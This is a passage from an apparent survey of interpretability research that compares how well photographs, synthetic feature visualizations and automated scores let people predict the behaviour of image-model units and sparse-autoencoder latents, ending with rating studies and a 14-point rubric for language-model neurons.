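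The choice of text also matters, because a neuron that seems to respond to one thing on ordinary web text might behave differently on the prompts that cause trouble. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people turned to interpretability partly to anticipate surprising behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Goodfire's descriptions predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire, but the comparison was with random text, which is much easier to rule out than text that nearly fits the description.

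A fair comparison would show raters neuron sides and SAE latents from the same model without telling them which is which. For each unit, the raters would see examples from the whole activation range, write a description, and then predict the unit's response to near misses and to held-out examples. Random directions, which Goodfire has used for comparison, would serve as a baseline. If neurons did as well as latents, the main reason for training a dictionary would be to find concepts spread across several neurons. If neurons did well only on strong activations, the remaining disagreement would be about how much weak activations matter. Finding a second circuit like the one Olah and Cammarata thought they had found, and showing that later neurons recover the hidden signal, would be direct evidence for superposition. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

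## Do examples help people predict a unit better than synthetic images?

The cat and car neuron got its reputation partly from synthetic visualizations. Researchers could always check these against photographs, but many considered photographs less precise evidence. Later experiments on image models tested that view by having people predict how units respond to new pictures.

### The case for synthetic images

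Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images can separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Nearly every photograph of a dog's eyes also shows the rest of its face, so the photographs that excite the unit most will make it look like a dog-face detector. Optimization changes pixels only in ways that raise the activation, so it should not add a muzzle or ears that don't affect the unit.

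Unconstrained optimization produces noisy patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, or require the image to keep activating the unit after small shifts, rotations and changes of size. These constraints make the image easier to read, but they also build in the researcher's idea of what an image should look like. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum with unconstrained optimization at one end and dataset photographs at the other. Moving towards the photographs makes misleading correlations more likely to return.

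The article also argues for keeping the photographs, because they are naturally varied and can show what activates a unit weakly as well as strongly. In one case, a single synthetic image suggested that a channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthetic images, some without eyes, suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

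### A forced-choice experiment

Borowski and colleagues compared synthetic images with photographs in a forced-choice task, in which participants had to pick one of two new images. They expected synthetic images to beat photographs, the simple baseline.

The researchers used Inception V1, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. It has nine modules with four branches each, and they picked one channel at random from each of the 36 branches. They added nine channels that looked easy to interpret, for a total of 45. To rank photographs for a channel, they ran the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set through the network and averaged the channel's activation over all positions in each image. They used the activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, so a channel's activation could be negative.

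Each trial used two kinds of material:

- The reference images were nine that activate the channel very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. In the natural condition they were photographs from the two ends of the ranking. In the synthetic condition the researchers generated them with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including a term that pushes the nine images to differ from one another. A third condition had no references.
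- The query images were always two photographs, one from near each end of the ranking, and neither was among the references. A small bug meant that the strong query came from ranks 91 to 110 instead of the very top, but this is still within the top quarter of 1 per cent.

The weak references appeared on one side of the screen, the strong ones on the other and the queries in the middle. Participants chose the query they thought would activate the channel strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3 with the same click. They had unlimited time and learned the right answer after every trial. Each of the ten participants judged all 45 channels in all three conditions, with different query photographs each time. The order of the natural and synthetic blocks alternated between participants. Occasional catch trials, in which one query was a copy of a reference image, tested attention, and participants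 missed only 2 of 180.

Participants were right 92 per cent of the time with natural references, 82 per cent with synthetic references and, with no references, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with natural references than with synthetic ones, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. If people knew the answer on some trials and guessed on the rest, these scores would mean that they knew it on 84 per cent of trials with natural references and 64 per cent with synthetic ones.

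Natural images worked better on average, but synthetic images worked better for some channels. For one channel, nine of the ten participants answered correctly with natural references and four with synthetic ones. For another, the numbers were reversed, probably because the photographs were too varied for people to see what they shared. Ten answers per channel is a small sample, but these cases suggest that the better kind of reference depends on the channel.

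### Experts, hand-picked units and larger samples

The ten participants all knew about image-recognition networks. In a second experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested ten experts and 13 lay people on 80 channels. They described the strong references to the lay people as a computer program's favourite images. The two groups did about equally well, and both did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

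Hand-picked channels were barely easier to predict than random ones. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the results for natural and synthetic references. With only nine hand-picked channels, the experiment can rule out a large advantage but not a small one. Published visualizations of hand-picked units may therefore be less misleading than critics feared, at least for this task.

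The following year, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main comparison with 260 online crowd workers. Each worker saw only one kind of reference and judged nine channels, all from the same type of branch. The table compares the three runs, which all used nine strong and nine weak references.

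| Experiment | Participants | Natural references | Synthetic references | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 experts | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Second laboratory experiment | 10 experts, 13 lay people | 91% | 72% | 19 points |
| Online repeat | 260 crowd workers | 84% | 65% | 19 points |

Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did in all three experiments. The scores for synthetic images varied more than those for photographs, from 65 to 82 per cent, perhaps because the experiments used different people and different sets of channels. The gap was smallest in the first experiment, which people usually quote.

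### How many images, and which kind

Papers on synthetic visualization often show a single image per unit. The second laboratory experiment tested whether this is enough by varying the number of images (one or nine) and whether participants saw only strong images or weak ones too. With one strong image, people were right 73 per cent of the time for a photograph and 64 per cent for a synthetic image. Adding more images or weak ones raised both scores, but the score for photographs rose more. The gap was widest with nine strong and nine weak images, when people were right 91 per cent of the time for photographs and 72 per cent for synthetic images.

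Weak references help because people can answer by recognising the weak query and choosing the other one, as several participants reported doing. Someone could therefore score well while knowing more about what suppresses a channel than about what excites it. An ordinary dashboard offers little help of this kind because nearly all text leaves a latent at exactly zero. There is no "weakest" example to show, and the closest equivalent is a near miss.

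Participants also rated how well sets of synthetic images explained sets of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. After the second experiment, ratings had improved significantly for only one of the three channels tested. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to study. Others said their gut feeling was more reliable than careful comparison, and the researchers were often surprised that people had chosen correctly. People can evidently predict a channel without being able to say what it detects.

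### Did the task favour photographs?

Both queries were photographs, and the strongly activating one came from the same top group as the natural references. Participants with natural references could look for the photograph that matched the others, whereas those with synthetic references had to relate photographs to a very different kind of image. The synthetic images also activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimization early to match the activations, the images showed hardly anything meaningful.

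They reply to this objection that people who want to explain a network mostly want to know how it behaves on natural inputs, so these are the right inputs for a test. They add that advocates of synthetic images consider it an advantage that the images don't depend on natural ones, because this should show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the extra precision should have helped people predict responses to photographs, but it didn't.

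This result supports using photographs to predict a unit's response, but it doesn't settle which kind of image shows the cause of that response. A participant who wrongly thinks that the dog-eye unit detects whole faces will still choose the right photograph, because a photograph that shows the eyes will almost always show the face too. The queries also came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation, which made the choice as easy as possible. Later studies used harder queries and more models, and critics have questioned the task itself.

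### Predicting the effect of hiding part of an image

To test causes more directly, Zimmermann and colleagues covered parts of photographs in their main experiment. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels painted over in the average colour of the pixels it replaced. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation as high as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows which part of the picture activates the channel should choose the copy in which that part is visible.

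The researchers collected data from 323 crowd workers and analysed 50 in each of five conditions, after excluding anyone who failed checks on attention and effort. Each worker judged 18 channels, two from each of the nine modules. The conditions differed only in the references:

| Condition | References | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | no images | 60% |
| Synthetic | nine synthetic images | 67% |
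| Natural | nine photographs | 66–67% |
| Mixed | five photographs and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Blurred | nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

Participants did better with any kind of reference image than with none, and no kind was significantly better than another. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

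People scored 60 per cent with no references, so they can sometimes guess from the picture alone. Zimmermann and colleagues found that simple rules did better. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 per cent, and so did choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch of pixels. People with references therefore scored about four points higher than someone could without knowing anything about the channel.

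The results are evidence against the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. If photographs mislead people by mixing causes with correlates, people should have scored lower with photographs than with synthetic images, but they didn't. Combining photographs with synthetic images, as *Feature Visualization* recommends, didn't help either. Nor did blurring everything but the most important patch, which is similar to how a dashboard shades the active tokens.

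The natural images also lost the large advantage they had in the first task, probably because the two tasks require different knowledge. A general impression of the references, such as stripes or outdoor scenes, can be enough to choose between queries that are different photographs, but two copies of one photograph give the same general impression, so a person has to know which part matters.

The test is too coarse to settle the dog-eye example, though. The square covers about 16 per cent of the picture, so it can easily hide the eyes and muzzle together, and someone who thinks the unit detects faces would usually give the same answer as someone who thinks it detects eyes. The margins of error are also consistent with a difference of about five points in favour of either synthetic or natural references. Performance varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference, and people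 tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects. Smaller squares or more precise edits might reveal an advantage for synthetic images that this experiment could not detect.

### Newer synthetic images

These experiments all used the 2017 method, which works less well on deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to fine detail. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the high frequencies carry the fine detail. The images that the 2017 method generated for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do.

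Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave and lets the optimization change only where the waves sit:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r lists the average magnitude, or strength, of each wave across a large set of photographs, and φ lists the phases, which determine the waves' positions. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. The optimization adjusts φ to raise the unit's activation. Fel and colleagues kept the magnitudes fixed because people recognise objects mainly from phase.

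In a test of MACO, 174 people did a version of the occlusion task. Participants saw older synthetic images, MACO images with or without a mask that fades unimportant regions, or no images. The units were 19 output classes, such as broccoli and cowboy boot, in each of three networks.

In a pilot with the original placement of the squares, people who saw no visualizations were right 83 per cent of the time, because one of the squares often fell on the background. Fel and colleagues therefore moved that square to another object in the picture or another part of the same object. This made the comparison fairer, but it means the scores can't be compared directly with those of Zimmermann and colleagues.

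Compared with no images, MACO images doubled the odds of a correct answer when they had the mask and multiplied the odds by about two and a half without the mask. If people were right 60 per cent of the time without images, for example, doubling the odds would bring them to 75 per cent. The older images raised the odds by about 30 per cent, which was not statistically significant. MACO images also did significantly better than the older images.

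The study had no condition with photographs, so it shows that synthetic images have improved but not that they now help people as much as photographs do. The choice of units also limits what we can conclude about dashboards. An output unit for broccoli has a known meaning, so a researcher could explain it with a picture of broccoli. Dashboards are mainly useful for internal units that nobody has labelled.

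Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, moved synthetic images closer to photographs. To visualize an internal unit, their method finds the image patches that excite it most, then optimizes a new image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those of the patches. It also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, so that grass behind a bird's beak is less likely to appear in the result. In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL images higher than MACO images for how well they matched a class name or, for internal units, the patches that excite the unit most. When participants described an image of a class in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL images were also closer to the correct label.

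The rating for internal units is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method modeled its images on highly activating patches and we should expect them to look similar. None of the three tasks asked people to predict how a unit would respond to a new picture. A method that starts from the strongest examples also needs evidence that its image gives readers information the examples don't.

### When a synthetic image has little to do with the unit

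The experiments with people assume that a synthetic image reflects how the unit normally works, even if it is hard to read. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that this assumption can fail. They altered networks so that the visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, including the *Mona Lisa*, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. This is possible because synthetic images differ enough from photographs for a network to process the two differently. The alteration requires access to the network, and the researchers present it more as a demonstration than as a likely threat.

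They then looked for a milder form of the same problem in an ordinary Inception V1. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. But through about the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were only about as similar to those of cat photographs as the activations of photographs from unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This could help explain why synthetic images were less useful for predicting responses to photographs, but the check covered only images made for output units, while Borowski and colleagues tested internal channels.

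Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a person can know exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and still not be sure which of the two values its activation on a new input will be closer to. Many different functions share the same two extremes, so being sure requires strong assumptions about the unit. Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted far better than chance from extreme images, so real channels are evidently more predictable than this worst case, at least when the new images are extreme too.

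The researchers recommend using synthetic images to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with dataset examples. They add that this combination may also be unreliable, since others have shown that natural examples can be manipulated too. The mathematical limit is also a reason for caution with panels of the photographs that activate a unit most strongly.

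## How far that understanding extends

In Borowski and colleagues' study, participants chose the right photograph 92 per cent of the time, but they judged channels from a single network, and both query images came from the extremes of each channel's activation range. Later researchers repeated the task on other networks, used less extreme queries and tried tasks other than forced choice.

### Nine image models

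The units of larger networks might be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so it is less likely to use one for several concepts, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned web images instead of about a million labelled photographs.

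The researchers picked at least 84 units at random from each model. Crowd workers did the forced-choice task with nine strong and nine weak reference images, and about 30 people judged each unit. The full dataset has more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Most differences between models weren't statistically significant, and people scored lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. The models' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, but people predicted the units of the more accurate models no better. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven models on which the researchers tried both.

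The study can't rule out small effects of scale. The researchers chose the number of units to detect a gap of 10 percentage points between two models, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. They could have missed a real gap of three or four points.

### Query images from below the top

The 80 per cent comes from the easiest version of the task. For each unit, the strong query ranked roughly 181st to 200th by activation among ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, just below the reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on captioned images, but took the strong queries from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations. They made the weak queries less extreme in the same way and kept the reference images at the extremes.

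Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and was even lower for harder queries. With synthetic reference images, it dropped almost to chance at the 99th percentile. The researchers didn't test these images on harder queries because accuracy with them was already fairly low in the easiest version of the task.

They describe the first step as making the task only slightly more difficult, but it is a large drop in rank from the reference images. The last column of the table gives the distance between the strong and weak queries, assuming a unit's activations follow a bell curve.

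| Strong query | Images that activate the unit more | Gap between queries, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | about 200 | 7.2 |
| 99th percentile | 12,800 | 4.7 |
| 95th percentile | 64,000 | 3.3 |
| 85th percentile | 192,000 | 2.1 |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because two images with similar activations give people less evidence. But even in the hardest pairs, the two images would differ in activation by about two standard deviations, and someone who understood the unit over its whole range could reasonably be expected to notice a difference of that size.

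Units that people predicted well at the extremes of activation were not reliably predictable on more ordinary images. The drop in a unit's score had little to do with its initial score, so a clear panel of top images is a poor guide to which units a reader will understand on more ordinary ones.

The harder task would be unfair if moderate activations had a different cause from strong ones, because the reference images wouldn't show that cause. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found one smooth peak in each. However, GoogLeNet wasn't one of the two networks in the harder test, and a smooth curve doesn't rule out several triggers. People may have learned a real pattern that becomes harder to see as it gets fainter, or the units may respond to other things at lower activations. Either way, the strongest examples are not enough to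 predict the unit.

The inputs that activate a latent most can be very different from others that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025) describes an example in DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels. Stevens, Chao and colleagues were looking for a latent that represents Brazil and found one that fires on Brazilian imagery, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most are of lamps. Someone who had seen only one of these responses would not have predicted the other.

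### Answering without the strong examples

Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study answered by recognising the weakly activating query image and choosing the other one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this strategy helps. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to.

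If the task measured only knowledge of what excites a unit, people should have been right 50 per cent of the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials). Both results are significantly above 50 per cent, and because they differ, the same raw score can mean different things for different models.

The published scores were 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline (60 and 53.6 per cent) leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. That reversal depends on the method of correction, though. If people instead always answered correctly on the units they understood and scored at the baseline on the rest, they understood the units in (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 57.5 per cent, of the ResNet-50 trials and (80 −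 53.6) / (100 − 53.6), or 56.9 per cent, of the ViT-B/32 trials, which is practically a tie.

The control therefore casts more doubt on close comparisons between models than on the finding that photographs help, since both published scores are far above both baselines. On the harder queries, a score of 60 per cent might reflect little more than elimination, although the baseline would probably fall too as the weak queries became less extreme.

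### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced forced choice with two tasks in which people cannot answer by ruling out a wrong option. In the localizability task, people click on the place in a new image where they think the unit fires. In the semanticity task, they write a short description of what the unit represents. Before each answer, they see a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that activate the unit strongly, and heatmaps that show where it fires in each photograph, but no images that activate it weakly.

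The units were SAE latents from six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers took the three latents that mattered most to a model's classification, leaving out dense latents that were active on more than 10 per cent of image patches. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

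To score a click, the researchers compute a heatmap for the new image with a method called RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the activation changes. Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is

s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

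Suppose a latent fires on a small part of the image, so 80 per cent of the pixels are below the average and m is 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 95 per cent of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875. A click on a pixel hotter than 60 per cent of the others scores 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375.

Colin and colleagues call the score "chance-anchored" because a click on a pixel of mean heat always scores 0.5. But random clicking averages 0.5 only when half the pixels are below the mean. With m at 0.8, four fifths of random clicks fall below the mean and score 0.25 on average, while the rest average 0.75, so the overall average is 0.35. The scale therefore scores latents that fire in a small area somewhat more harshly.

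A more serious concern is that people tend to click on the main object in a photograph. The researchers chose latents that mattered for classifying photographs, so many of these latents probably fire on the main object, and a person could score above 0.5 without understanding the latent. A control with uninformative examples, like the one Colin and colleagues ran for a forced-choice task, would show how large this effect is.

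The descriptions received two scores. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and small crops around the point in each of the nine photographs where the latent activates most strongly. It is measured with a CLIP model, which places text and images in a common space. Unrelated text and images score about 0.19, and the best descriptions about 0.35. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. The table gives the results, with localizability multiplied by 100.

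| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

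ViT-B beat the four similarly sized models trained without labels on all three measures of interpretability. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are the most reliable part of this result, because both stayed at the bottom when the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method. With those heatmaps, however, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from about 6 points to less than 2, and both overtook ViT-S. The test may also favour models trained with labels, because all the images came from ImageNet and the latents were those most useful for classifying them.

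Locality, the degree to which a latent fires in one small part of an image, predicted which models had the more interpretable latents, while performance on classification and two other vision tasks did not. Its rank correlation with localizability was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order. With only six models, this is suggestive at best. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on single units of their convolutional networks and found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people predicted it.

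### Feeling sure and being right

People were most confident about DINOv2, although its latents came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. They were fairly sure of their descriptions but described the same latent differently. SigLIP had the lowest confidence and was near the bottom on every other measure, so low confidence didn't always go with better understanding. The average ratings ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68, so the order of the models shouldn't be given much weight.

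Confidence is more useful for comparing single answers. In the forced-choice study of nine models, when the references were photographs, people who gave the top confidence rating were right more often than people who gave the lowest for almost every model. With synthetic references, this was true of two models at most. A dashboard reader may therefore have a fair sense of which of a model's units are clearer, but that sense is a poor way to compare models and can't replace a test on new images.

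### Replacing people with a similarity measure

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Several researchers have therefore tried to replace the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an interpretability index, the average similarity between pairs of the five images that activate a unit most. To check their similarity measure against people, they had a program do the forced-choice task by picking the query closest to any of the strong references, then compared its choices with those of human participants. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect,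 agreement reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50 and was lower in later layers. The program also did worse as the queries became less extreme. The index uses only the five strongest images, so it can't show whether a unit whose top images look alike behaves differently at lower activations.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, built a closer imitation of the task, the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned to match people's judgments of which images look alike. For each query, the program computes the average similarity to the strong references minus the average similarity to the weak ones. Call this difference D₁ for the strong query and D₂ for the weak query. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

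P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(D₁ − D₂) / 0.16))

and the score is the average of P over 20 pairs of queries. (The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, but the scores it reports are possible only if 0.16 is a divisor.) If D₁ is 0.2 and D₂ is −0.05, P is about 0.83. It would be just the same if the strong query resembled both sets equally, so that D₁ was 0, and the weak query clearly matched the weak set, with D₂ at −0.25. Like a person, the program can succeed by elimination.

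Across the units in the nine-model dataset, the score's correlation with human accuracy on this task was 0.80. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because each unit's human accuracy is measured from only about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. They then used the score to choose units nobody had tested, 42 that it rated easiest and 42 that it rated hardest in each of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In an experiment with 236 people, accuracy was highest on the units rated easiest, lowest on those rated hardest, and in between on randomly chosen units.

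The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, a trend that had not appeared for photographs in the human experiment on nine models. Most of the difference between models came from a tail of units that scored near chance, and the best units scored about equally well in every model. These scores come from the easy version of the task, though, and a unit that scored 0.99 could still become hard to predict at the 95th percentile.

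Other measures rate the example set itself. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clear a set's common theme is and whether the set contains several distinct themes, and compares the results with people's judgments.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapt the simulation test used for language models to images. The test scores a description by the correlation between predicted and real activations. They divide each image into 16 squares and have one model caption every square. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a latent and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the latent's activation on every square of ten more images, five that strongly activate the latent and five chosen at random.

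In a study with 16 people, the program's scores on 14 images correlated at 0.62 with people's scores, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.87. The images covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water. Average scores for the autoencoders were low, mostly between 0.05 and 0.43, but a vague caption can also cause a low score. Standard measures of autoencoder quality, such as how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations, did not correlate strongly with this score.

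### Checking latents against labelled concepts

Some image collections already have human-written labels, so a researcher can test a latent on every image. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs labeled with details such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labeled with the objects in them. They treat a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

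For each label they look for the latent that best matches it according to the F₁ score, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

F₁ = 2 × specificity × sensitivity / (specificity + sensitivity)

A latent with a specificity of 80 per cent and a sensitivity of 16 per cent would score only 0.27, however convincing its strongest examples looked. Klotz and colleagues also let up to three latents represent a label together, since an autoencoder may split one concept across several, and this consistently improved the match. But a simple classifier trained on the same model activations, using the labels, did much better than the latents, so the latents captured only part of what the model represents about these concepts.

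A latent can match a label without responding to the thing the label names. If spotted breasts are common in one species, a latent for that species' beak will match "spotted breast" fairly well. To test what the latents respond to, the researchers used an image editor to change one detail at a time, for example turning a solid breast pattern into a spotted one on the same bird against the same background. In the everyday scenes, they removed one kind of object. They checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected.

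Suppose they edit 100 pictures of birds from solid to spotted. The latents for "spotted" switch on in 40 pictures and off in 5, a net change of +0.35. The latents for "solid" switch off in 30 and on in 10, a net change of −0.20. The score is the first change minus the second, 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. If the latents had matched the labels only because of the species, the score would be close to zero.

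Good matches did not always pass this test. For one common autoencoder design, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four designs also scored lower on edited pictures in the largest dictionaries, even though their matches had kept improving or levelled off. A larger dictionary has more latents, so it is more likely to contain one that happens to correlate with a label. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but they tested nothing larger than 4,096 latents, and many dictionaries with public dashboards are several times that size.

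## Asking people to rate units or find the odd one out

People have mostly judged language-model units in one of two ways. In a rating study, they look at a unit's examples and say how well a single idea explains them. In an intruder test, they look for the one extract in a small set that does not activate the unit. Either way, the researcher should draw the units at random, mix units from different sources and hide where each came from. Hiding the source matters because the raters have often been the people who built the method under test.

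### Setting the bar for "interpretable"

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes an early, simple version. The researchers ran every prefix of every sentence in a training corpus through a language model. The prefixes of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron they studied, they kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

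This criterion is easy to meet, because a neuron with eight unrelated triggers, each responsible for three of the examples, would pass as easily as a neuron with one trigger. Only one student annotated each neuron, so we don't know whether a second student would have found the same patterns.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used a much stricter standard. They tested whether an activation function they had designed to push each concept into a single neuron made neurons easier to understand. Raters saw about 20 extracts per neuron, each a few paragraphs long, with red shading showing activation strength. After one or two minutes, they marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

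For each of five model sizes, the sample had 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from the new design. Another 60 came from a control model, for 660 in all. The raters saw the neurons in random order without knowing which model each came from. Each neuron took one or two minutes to rate, so the study needed 11 to 22 hours of rating.

In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent with the new design. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 33 per cent (20 neurons) for the ordinary design and 42 per cent (25 neurons) for the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in a large model may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a rater can't work out in two minutes.

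One of the three raters accepted about 20 per cent of the ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40 per cent. All three accepted about 60 per cent of the neurons from the new design, so the apparent benefit was 40 percentage points for the first rater and 20 for the others. When the raters compared notes afterwards, the stricter rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.

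Differences in strictness also complicate any measure of agreement. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 neurons, and one accepts 20 while the other accepts 40. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree on about 56 neurons, because both reject most of them. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If all 20 of the strict rater's neurons were among the lenient rater's 40, the two would agree on 80 neurons, and κ would be (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. The raters would rank the neurons consistently but get only a middling score, purely because their thresholds differed. A rank correlation has the opposite weakness, since it can be high even when one rater is far more generous than the other.

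Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to the paper that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt it. Their design may have made strong activations a worse guide to a neuron's overall meaning, since they found signs that the design hid some concepts by shrinking them to weaker activations. The panel of strongest examples would then look cleaner even though the neuron was no simpler. The panels also gave the raters almost no evidence about sensitivity.

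### The 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues designed their 2023 rating study to avoid judging units by their strongest examples alone. The rater works through six steps:

| Step | What the rater does | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forms an interpretation from the promoted tokens and from examples at every level of activation | none |
| 2 | Rates their confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| 3 | Rates how well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
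| 4 | Rates how well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| 5 | If some promoted tokens do not fit, checks whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| 6 | Rates how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

In the first step, the rater must commit to one interpretation before scoring. A rater who thinks a neuron responds to "citations, or Korean, or web requests" has no single interpretation to score.

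Step 5 is there because directions in a dictionary overlap. A latent for Arabic script slightly raises the scores of many unrelated tokens, and this interference doesn't count heavily against the interpretation if the Arabic tokens stand well clear of it. Step 6 discourages safe, vague answers such as "punctuation and common words". (Here "specific" means narrow, which is different from a unit's specificity.)

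The maximum is 14 rather than 15 because the point on step 5 is for stray tokens that can be excused, and a unit with full marks on step 4 has no stray tokens. A unit that scores 2 on step 4 can also reach 14 by earning the point on step 5.

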